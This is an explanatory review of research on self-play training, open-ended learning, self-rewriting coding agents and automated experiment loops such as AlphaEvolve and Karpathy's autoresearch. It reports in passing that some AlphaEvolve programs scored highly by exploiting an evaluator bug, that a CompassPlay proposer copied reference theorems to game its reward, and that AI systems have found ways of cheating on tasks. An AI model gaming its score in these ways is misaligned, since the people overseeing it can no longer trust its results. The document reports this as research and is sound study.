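A coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) improved its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though the tasks it set itself were all about code. Its coding average rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. Overall it beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, although such models had trained on as many as tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests resembling the training tasks,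 the smallest model seemed to level off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dropped the external verifier altogether. Their proposer writes mathematics questions in words, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If *p̂* is the share of the ten answers that match it, the proposer's basic reward is

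*r* = 1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|.

At *p̂* = 0.1 the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. At 0.5 it is 1, the maximum, and at 0.9 it is back to 0.2. The formula therefore aims for the even contest that AlphaZero got automatically by playing itself. Absolute Zero's formula has a different favourite:

| Solve rate | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

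Absolute Zero can favour tasks that the solver nearly always fails, because Python guarantees that an answer exists. R-Zero has no such guarantee. If its solver gives ten different answers in ten attempts, a *p̂* of 0.1, the question may simply make no sense. R-Zero's "solve rate" also measures only how often the solver's answers agree. If five of the ten answers share the same mistake, the proposer gets the maximum reward and the solver trains on a wrong answer.

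R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch. The penalty equals the share of the batch that the similar questions make up. Once the proposer has trained for a while, the system freezes it, has it write 8,000 questions and keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these, and the cycle starts again. After three cycles, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6 to 49.1. Questions from an untrained proposer produced about a third of that gain, so some of the benefit comes from practice alone.

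Neither reward depends on whether a problem is worth solving. This may not matter for training, since a pointless exercise can still teach a useful skill, but in research people want the answers themselves.

### How the loops stall

Huang and colleagues kept their loop running and found that every model eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first iteration. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three iterations before declining. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five iterations, and the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost exactly where it had started. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 54.7 to 53.1. Larger models seem to take longer to decline, so extrapolating from these small models to the largest ones is risky.

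Li and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call a "diversity illusion". R-Zero's questions became more repetitive during training even though its repetition penalty kept falling. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier iterations without being penalized. It also compares wording, and a puzzle about chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about cars and wheels, even if the same pair of equations solves both. Another language model judged whether new questions duplicated old ones, and the share it marked as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

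This narrowing of proposals to a few recurring kinds is called diversity collapse. Dineen and colleagues found that in R-Zero nearly all of it happens between the first and second iterations. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the solver's average score on the proposer's questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 in that time, well above the 0.7 limit past which the system discards a question as too easy. Measures of repeated wording barely changed, so someone tracking only those would have missed the collapse. A remedy that started after the first iteration might have come too late.

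They also found that the proposer's answers to its own questions became less accurate. In the first iteration, between 56% and 81% were correct, depending on the set-up. By the last, only about 32% to 39% were. The solver's answers can disagree with each other because a question is hard or because it is flawed, so rewarding disagreement encourages both kinds of question.

Self-play still has limits when a reliable verifier rejects bad answers. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared models before and after training with Absolute Zero. Each model had *k* attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better when *k* was small. The original models did better when *k* was large, but that difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more reliable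 at solving problems they could already solve occasionally.

Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play cannot reach solutions outside the original model's range, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model produces. This seems too strong for long runs. Learning an easier problem changes the model, which may then occasionally solve a harder one that the original would practically never have solved. But the proposer still has to supply useful intermediate problems, and making problems difficult does not guarantee that they are useful. When Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero's proposer the R-Zero reward, final accuracy fell by 2%. They tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose outputs also became less varied during training.

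When a solver's responses lose variety, the proposer can stop learning too. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that under one common training method the solver began to give nearly the same response every time, so it solved each problem either always or never. The proposer got no reward in either case, which left it with no signal to learn from.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study that concluded that a system collapses by default unless it both controls what enters its training set and ties its rewards to something real. R-Zero is weak on both counts. Most attempts to repair self-play strengthen one or the other.

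### Keeping the problems varied

Li and colleagues' R-Diverse stores the questions from every iteration and reduces the proposer's reward both when a new question resembles any single old one and when it is close to the old ones on average. To compare questions by more than their wording, R-Diverse uses a separate coding model to translate each one into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and another network to turn that program into a vector. The solver also trains on some older questions so that it does not forget them.

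With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved through all five iterations, from 42.6 to 52.6, and the 8-billion-parameter model went from 49.2 to 56.5. The share of duplicate questions fell from 59% to 53%, better than R-Zero but still more than half. The smaller model's gains slowed from about 2.7 points per iteration over the first three to about 1 point over the last two, and the larger model's slowed from about 2.1 to 0.5. Five iterations are enough to show that R-Diverse avoids R-Zero's early decline, but both models could easily be approaching a plateau.

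Dineen and colleagues tried a much simpler method. Their "vocabulary dropout" blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, except for a few symbols needed for formatting, and draws a new random set for every batch. If the proposer finds a template that earns a high reward, it may not have the words to use it again in the next batch. They compare this to the rules of a game, which limit a player's moves, but the analogy is loose because the rules of chess also give moves their meaning and a random ban on words does not. At 8 billion parameters, the method reached an average accuracy of 43.8% after five iterations, compared with 39.4% for ordinary R-Zero.

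The gain seems to come from better questions. Dineen and colleagues took the last set of questions from each run, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a fresh model on each set. The model trained on the dropout questions reached 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on the ordinary questions. At 4 billion parameters, however, banning 15% of the vocabulary raised accuracy by only one point, and banning 25% lowered it. The decline in correct answers continued in every version. The most obvious way to add randomness, sampling less probable words, broke the system before it finished an iteration.

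A more principled approach might define variety by its effect on the solver. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) proposes a measure of diversity for the theorems a proposer generates, proves that it gives a lower bound on a kind of diversity centred on the prover, and describes a proposer that increases it. Such a proposer could in principle keep a loop varied without new human problems, but a mathematical guarantee of variety is little evidence that anyone would want the theorems.

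### Giving the proposer a destination

Bailey and colleagues instead told the proposer which problems the solver should eventually solve. They began with 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Most came from a collection of mathematics problems written by people, from primary school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean.

In Self-Guided Self-Play, the solver attempts every target theorem eight times per round. For each target the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem. A third role, the guide, scores that theorem for relevance to the target and for clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty reward. The difficulty reward is 1 minus the solve rate, or zero if the solver never proved the theorem or the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. All three roles start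 from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the guide does not change during the run.

They ran this for about 200 rounds, far longer than earlier studies, and fitted a curve to estimate how many targets it would eventually solve. The estimated limit was 7% higher than for reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts, the new method solved almost 10%, though it took 8 million attempts. It also outperformed a 671-billion-parameter model, but the comparison favors the smaller model, which had trained on the same theorems throughout, while the large one had only four attempts at each.

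The most informative experiments removed parts of the method. Without the guide, the estimated limit fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%, not much more than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fit. But the proposer's theorems became much stranger. More than 80% ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. This version produced more solvable exercises than the full method but solved fewer targets. When Bailey and colleagues also stopped showing the proposer the targets, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the list of human problems mattered more than the guide.

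Another experiment used a proposer that does not learn, the approach behind Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof. This beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer produced, and even a good starting proposer did not keep supplying new ones.

*CompassPlay* (2026) also gives the proposer a direction, but in one version never shows it the destination. When a model trains on a problem, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce its error. CompassPlay computes the gradient *g* for a proposed task and the gradient *g*_ref for a small set of reference problems, then rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between them:

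*r* = (*g* · *g*_ref) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*_ref‖).

A value near 1 means that a small training step on the task would also reduce the error on the reference problems. Two equally difficult tasks can therefore earn very different rewards, which cannot happen under the formulas in Absolute Zero and R-Zero.

The coding experiment used 32 mathematics problems with solutions as its reference set, but the solver still practised only on coding tasks. Average accuracy was 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with Absolute Zero's reward. Calculating the gradients takes a lot of compute, however, and with equal compute the advantage was about one point or less. In the same comparison, a single run that trained only the solver did about as well on mathematics as Absolute Zero's full method. Teaching the proposer to aim for difficulty seems to have helped with coding but not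 with mathematics.

In Lean, CompassPlay used the solver's own earlier proofs as references, and the proposer could see the statements of the theorems they proved. The proposer soon learned to copy those statements, because copying was the surest way to match the reference. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new statement differed from the old one cut this to under 0.5%. The corrected system solved as many targets in 93 iterations as a system rewarded for difficulty solved in 150, and used 40% less computing. But rewarding difference alone did worse than rewarding difficulty. Each method had only one run in Lean, and by iteration 150 the totals were close, with 2,031 targets solved by the corrected system and 2,010 by the one rewarded for difficulty.

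### How much human choice is left

Whether these remedies bring back human problem choice depends on which level of choice is meant. In Self-Guided Self-Play, people supplied the specific questions and the machine chose the intermediate steps, much as a supervisor might hand a student a list of theorems to prove. The guide also reflects some human taste, because Bailey and colleagues spent a long trial run reading the generated theorems, noting their faults and rewriting the guide's instructions to penalise them. The term "self-guidance" fits the run itself, but people had already told the model what a good problem looks like.

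Choosing CompassPlay's 32 problems is closer to choosing an area, because they steer the system towards a certain sort of mathematics without specifying what it practises. This involves very little human choice, and nobody had to repeat it during training. If such a small reference set could guide a loop for years, people would hardly be a bottleneck. The Lean version uses the solver's own proofs as references, but the theorems they prove come from the same human-sourced list as Bailey and colleagues' targets, so it is less independent of people than it looks.

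R-Diverse adds no problems. It relies on a separate coding model and on its designers' decision to treat two questions as alike if similar programs solve them. This rule defines repetition without specifying which questions are worth asking. Vocabulary dropout adds only random numbers and a setting for how many words to remove. These two methods show that self-play can last longer without anyone choosing more problems, though so far only over five iterations and in a subject that people chose.

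"Zero data" is also a generous description, because all of these models had learned from enormous amounts of human text, including many exercises, before self-play began. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write 1,000 queries each with no examples. The most varied set had a Vendi score (the effective number of different kinds of query) of only 12.0. Drawing on a pool of 175 example instructions raised the score to 29.1, above the pool's own 20.0. So a little outside material can help a model write queries that are more varied than the material itself. The score measures only variety, and the result does not show that the examples had to come from people.

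Bailey and colleagues' run without targets is the best direct evidence that people must choose the questions, but the scoring is biased against a proposer that cannot see the human-sourced theorems, because it counts how many of them the solver proves. The solver might have learned a lot of mathematics that those theorems do not test. The convoluted theorems produced without the guide make this doubtful, but the experiment could not have detected such learning.

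Applying self-play to research is even harder. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies and found them concentrated in subjects where a machine can check the answers. They regard designing a reward for scientific discovery that captures novelty and impact as an unsolved problem.

### What would settle the question

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle whether self-play can sustain itself. The R-Zero studies stop after five iterations, and the long Lean runs rely on human targets. Bailey and colleagues' version without targets comes closest, but its proposer had known faults, as it had neither a memory of past problems nor a judge.

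A fair test would use a proof checker, so that wrong answers could not accumulate, and compare several loops with the same computing budget. One would work towards targets set by humans. Another would set its own targets by writing ambitious conjectures and working towards those it could not yet prove, with every known protection against repetition. A third would practise on the output of an untrained proposer. Mathematicians should write the test theorems after training starts, and the theorems should cover areas that no loop had targeted. The original model should also attempt them a very large number of times, to show whether self-play had added new abilities or only made old ones more reliable.

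A convincing run would need at least two hundred rounds, and probably a thousand or more, because R-Diverse's gains were already slowing by the fifth iteration and the run should continue well past the point where the curve with human targets flattens. It would also need several repetitions and at least three model sizes, the largest far above the 14 billion parameters of the biggest model trained in these studies. If larger models only stall later, self-play has a limit that more computing postpones, but if the level they reach also keeps rising, that limit may not matter much in practice.

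When the self-directed loop stops improving, the researchers should give one copy of the system a few hundred new problems from people and another copy the same number from an unrelated AI system. If only the human problems restart progress, that would be strong evidence that people supply something the machines lack. If both sets work equally well, the loop needed new problems, regardless of who chose them.

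## Open-endedness: systems built to keep finding new problems

Since the early 1990s, a small group of researchers has tried to build systems that never run out of new problems. Their goal is open-endedness, which means that a process keeps producing things that are new and worth learning from. Their usual model is natural evolution. Tall trees, for example, created the problem of reaching their leaves, and giraffes and caterpillars are two of the solutions. Life has kept creating such problems for billions of years without anyone choosing them.

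### Artificial life

The first attempts ran evolution inside a computer. Tom Ray's Tierra begins with a single "ancestor" program that copies itself. As *Models of Extinction* explains, the copies compete for processor time and memory, and the programmer sets no score for them to maximise. Copying errors produce variants, and those that reproduce fastest become more common. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown adapted the idea to a two-dimensional grid and saw no fundamental limit to the complexity the system could reach, given enough time.

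Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a way to check such hopes. They measured species diversity, the rate at which new adaptations appeared, and the average adaptive activity that species built up over their lifetimes. Because a species can also persist through luck, they ran a "shadow" version of the model with random selection to estimate how much activity chance alone would produce. They sorted systems by whether adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. The fossil record showed unbounded growth, but Echo, an artificial ecology designed by John Holland, did not.

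Other artificial worlds did no better. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that in Evita, a system much like Tierra, adaptive success grew for a while and then stayed constant. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, researchers have long recognised that neither Tierra nor Avida is open-ended, and they suspect that the programs quickly exhaust a fairly simple environment. Adami and colleagues responded by adding a sequence of arithmetical operations to make the environment more complex, but they specified the operations themselves, so humans were again choosing the problems.

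The fossil record is a demanding comparison, because no computer run comes close to half a billion years of life on a whole planet. But more time would probably not help a system that levels off early. These simulated worlds leveled off even though no human objective constrained them.

Newer artificial worlds contain language models instead of small programs. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes one in which the agents have no preset objective. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports 15 long simulations in which groups of models interacted freely. The groups kept varying their wording, but the range of meanings narrowed, and separate runs converged on similar content. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, were much more varied. The drop in variety from early to late in a run was small compared with the gap between the models and the humans, so the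 groups were probably narrow almost from the start. Reddit threads also draw in newcomers with different experiences, which a closed group of models lacks.

### Searching without an objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took a different approach with novelty search, which rewards a system only for doing something new. Suppose a robot trying to leave a maze is scored on how close it is to the exit. A dead end separated from the exit only by a wall will look like the best place. A search that follows the score goes there and stays, because every route out of the dead end lowers the score at first.

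Novelty search ignores the exit. It keeps an archive of earlier behaviours, such as where each robot finished, and scores a new behaviour *x* by its average distance from the *k* most similar ones:

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ distance(*x*, *xᵢ*), summed over the *k* nearest behaviours *xᵢ*.

Once many robots have finished in the dead end, finishing there earns almost no reward, so the search spreads elsewhere and may come across the exit. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, report that this worked in misleading mazes and in teaching simulated robots to walk. They say it worked because the route to a good solution often passes through "stepping stones" that look nothing like it. For example, the microwave oven came out of radar research.

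This is a real argument against giving a research loop one fixed score, but someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between two behaviours. Finishing position is a sensible measure in a maze. There is no equally obvious measure for scientific ideas, and a system can exploit a poor measure by producing endless trivial variations. The maze also never changes, so the search eventually has nowhere new to go.

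### POET and its obstacle courses

POET tries to get around this by inventing the environments as well as the solutions. It trains two-legged walkers in a flat, simulated world, and each walker has its own obstacle course. The first course is level ground, and the first walker is a neural network with random settings. POET then repeats three steps:

1. It takes courses whose walkers already score at least 200 and randomly changes features such as the height of the stumps or the width of the gaps. It tests each new course and rejects it if the walker scores below 50, which suggests that the course is too hard, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy. The most novel of the remaining courses get priority, and the oldest courses drop out when there are too many.
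2. It trains every walker a little more on its own course.
3. At intervals, it tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Transfer, the third step, often helped in ways nobody would have planned. In one run, the walker on level ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. After POET moved the standing walker back to level ground, that walker scored 349, while the kneeling one scored 309 with the same amount of training. About half of all attempts to replace a walker succeeded.

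Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same learning algorithm. A walker needed 230 points to solve a course, but the best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles because falling lost them 100 points. A gradual curriculum from level ground up to the target course, with as much computing as POET had used, often worked for the easier targets but fell far short on the harder ones. POET with transfer switched off never solved a course in the hardest category.

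All the target courses came from POET's own output, so the comparison favours POET. Direct training could not solve courses that POET had solved, but the experiments leave open whether POET could solve a course that someone else had picked. Wang and colleagues accept that it offers no such guarantee, which would matter to anyone who wanted a research loop to solve a particular problem.

POET also ran out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counted the courses that were new, were neither too hard nor too easy for any of the walkers produced so far, and were eventually solved. The total stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. The designers had described each course with a few hand-picked numbers, which allowed only a limited number of meaningfully different courses.

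In the enhanced version, a small evolving neural network draws the ground by computing the height at each horizontal position. In theory it can draw any landscape. The designers also needed a new measure of novelty, since stump heights and gap widths no longer described the courses. They ranked all the walkers by their performance on each course and treated a course as new if it changed the ranking. For example, a walker that lifts one leg high wastes energy on level ground but may come first among tall stumps.

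With these changes, the total was still rising after 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly in the second half. The richer landscapes seem to be the main reason. When Wang and colleagues tested the new novelty measure and an improved transfer rule separately on the old kind of course, each produced about the same range of courses as before, and only the amount of computation changed. They attribute the later slowdown to courses that take longer to master, but still expect the total to stop rising eventually, because a walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

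POET made more of its own choices than most self-play systems do. People chose the area (walking over obstacles), wrote the reward, and set the limits of 50 and 300, but POET chose every specific problem within that area. The loop stalled at the edge of the problem space people had given it, and a larger space kept it going longer.

### A definition that needs an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of open-endedness with two conditions, both relative to an observer who watches a system's output and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing everything up to item *t*.

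The output is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* with

E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)],

where E is the expected value. However much the observer has seen, something less predictable is always on its way. The output is learnable if, whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)],

so that seeing more of the past always makes a given item easier to predict.

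A television showing random static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that the output gets no less predictable. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, the output stays surprising but fails the second condition, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended can depend on the observer. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended to an engineering student, who finds the designs surprising and can learn from them. A mouse could learn nothing from the same designs, and an alien that already knew all of aeronautics would not be surprised by them. The observer's memory also matters. Someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones and stop understanding the later ones. An AI with a better memory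 could therefore find its own output open-ended long after people had stopped being able to follow it. Hughes and colleagues say that human observers should take priority for safety.

The observer also decides what is interesting, by choosing which errors count. An observer who cares about the exact pattern of pebbles on a beach could judge a system open-ended even if everybody else finds it worthless. The definition therefore rules out static, but it rules out drift only if the observer's interests match what people value. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins might end up producing obscure theorems or useless molecules.

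The definition also does not fully rule out flattening, because a system could meet it while the growth in surprise shrank to almost nothing. If the prediction errors for successive items were 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, each would be larger than the last and the first condition would always hold, but the error would never reach 2.

Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time. One example is AdA, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world. They put its limit at about a month of training, because its novelty began to level off after that. By their definition, a language model trained once on a fixed dataset is not open-ended to anyone able to model that dataset. This argument is weaker for a model that also runs experiments and learns from the results.

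*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) instead requires the learner to keep acquiring enough useful information about its environment to sustain improvements in its performance. This excludes the pebbles unless they help improve performance, but someone then has to define performance. *TerraLingua* raises a more general problem with most definitions. They require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, but an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty the researchers did not foresee.

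### Asking a language model what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Earlier systems often chose tasks by learning progress, so the agent practised tasks on which its success rate was changing. That avoids impossible tasks, but an agent can make steady progress forever on slightly different ways of arranging silverware. Because people write so much about what they find interesting or dull, a model trained on their writing might recognise the difference without a formula that defines it.

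The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers selected 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, plus 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They told GPT-3 which tasks the agent already did well and asked which others people would find interesting. OMNI then cut the chance of practising a boring task to a thousandth of what it would have been based on learning progress alone.

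| How the system picked tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The agent even learned more of the boring tasks when it ignored them, presumably because the skills overlap. Choosing tasks with GPT-3 worked almost as well as using an "oracle" built to always identify the interesting ones.

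But the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and most people would agree with them at a glance. The result is good evidence that a language model can spot repetition, even when the researchers disguised it with synonyms or by joining two tasks together. It is much weaker evidence that a model can choose between two different research questions that both look sensible. The system had also learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, so it had almost none left to learn.

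In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned more tasks this way than when it trained on randomly generated ones, many of which were far too hard. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has the model write the environments in code. A second check compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive to determine whether it is different in an interesting way.

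These systems get their standard for which problems are worthwhile from the human writing used to train the language model. Nobody has to approve each problem, so human judgement does not slow the loop down. The archive keeps the record of what is new up to date, but the standard for what is worthwhile stays fixed after training, which could become a problem over years of research as people's values change.

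### Agents that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a simple coding agent, made of a language model and the code that directs it. The agent studies the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

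Any version in the archive can become the next parent. Versions with higher scores and fewer working offspring are more likely to be chosen, but weaker versions are sometimes chosen too. The ancestors of the eventual best agent included two that scored lower than their parents, so a system that always built on the highest-scoring version would have abandoned that lineage.

After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real software bugs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. It had, for example, given itself more precise editing tools and begun to make several attempts and pick the best. The gains soon tapered off when the agents that rewrote the code stayed unchanged from the start. Without the archive, a single bad change made all later progress harder.

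The improvements carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model than the one it had evolved with, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks tried, compared with 19% for the original agent. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original agent.

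The Darwin Gödel Machine could change how it worked, but it could not change its benchmarks, which people had chosen. The language model, the archive rules and the method of picking parents also stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run. The 80 rounds on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

Several successors change how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by how productive an agent's descendants are. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses what it calls comparative evolution.

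*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the most ambitious successor. In the original machine, a fixed procedure written by people determined what the agent tried to improve. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. The researchers tested it on predicting whether conferences would accept papers and on designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. Each number below is the median test score from five runs.

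| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences, because the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, but matching that version without human adaptation is still an achievement. Both the archive and the editable procedure clearly helped.

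The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With their improvement procedures held fixed, the hyperagents raised the score from zero to 0.630 in 50 rounds, while the original procedure made no progress. The evolved procedures included generally useful methods, such as keeping notes on what had worked. But when the hyperagents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier training reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier training made the loop improve faster, but there is little sign that it raised the level the loop eventually reached.

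*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents as "fully open-ended", but Zhang and colleagues, who created them, say that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement and that the tasks and the evaluation never change. In the main experiments, people also fixed the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the system generate new tasks as its abilities grow, which would bring back the problem that POET and OMNI were meant to solve.

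Adding variety to the search may not be enough either. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) examines searches in which language models keep proposing candidates built on the same underlying principle. The experiments added several kinds of variety from the start, but only 17 of 65 runs were not diagnosed as collapsed. A few runs did much better than the rest, but no method produced such runs reliably. An archive can preserve an unusual idea only after the model proposes it.

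Some of the field's pioneers, including Lehman and Jeff Clune, who both worked on POET and OMNI, now give people a larger role. In *AI Finds A Way*, they join Dharna, Lu and other colleagues (2026) in collecting 26 cases of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their makers, from brilliant moves in Go to ways of cheating on the task. They argue that this creativity can speed up science when people set well-scoped objectives, check the results rigorously and keep using scientists' judgement throughout.

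## Experiment loops that optimise a fixed score

Many automated research loops have less freedom than POET had. People fix the problem and the score, and an agent chooses every experiment. The score comes from running real code, so the agent can't be rewarded just for agreeing with its own mistakes, as R-Zero's models could. Most of these loops still undergo the diversity collapse that affects self-play training, although many produce useful results.

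### What people write beforehand

Karpathy's autoresearch uses three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent is not allowed to change it. The second holds the training program, about 630 lines of Python, which the agent can rewrite freely. The third contains Karpathy's instructions in plain text. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the instructions cover what the agent should do, what it must leave alone, and when it should stop and report results.

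AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs instead of only the current best. A language model alters existing programs, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and selection gradually improves the population (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The user has to supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026).

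Evaluation functions are hard to write. Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians during three months in which users ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. The mathematicians often worked out exactly what they wanted only by running the system and revising the goal. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. Google DeepMind's own experts found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked for a program that searches for an arrangement within a time limit than when they asked for the arrangement itself. Some programs also got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluation function mishandled, so someone had to fix it. The score is fixed during a run, but people can revise it between runs, and they do much of their choosing then.

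### What the loops achieve

Karpathy let his agent run for two days. According to Kahn, it tried 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, so at least some of them worked beyond the small model the agent had experimented on.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing cached data in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. AlphaEvolve also helped a neural network for planning electricity grids find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. The company chose which successes to report, so these results don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. They also come from the kind of problem it suits best. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the system with a recommendation to use it in fields where people can measure progress clearly.

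*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop for developing a program to align recitations of the Quran with the text, starting from one that gave no answer for any input. The best result did about ten times better on held-out data than a system people had refined by hand for months, and it replaced that system in a working application.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good training settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) tested this claim on Karpathy's own task. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three runs, starting from a score of about 0.991 bits per byte, where lower is better. The best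 classical method reached 0.9768, effectively tied with the 0.9770 reached by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that could edit the code. The best score, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical algorithm made most of the proposals, but on 30% of trials the language model received the algorithm's internal state and could override it.

These results also include a clear case of a score levelling off because the search narrowed. When Ferreira and colleagues allowed a smaller language model to change only 14 settings, its proposals soon converged on a small region and its score stopped at 0.9904, hardly better than where it started. Much more improvement was possible, because the best classical method searched the same 14 settings and did better. They saw no meaningful improvement from any method after about 300 trials, but in that case the task itself may have had little improvement left to find.

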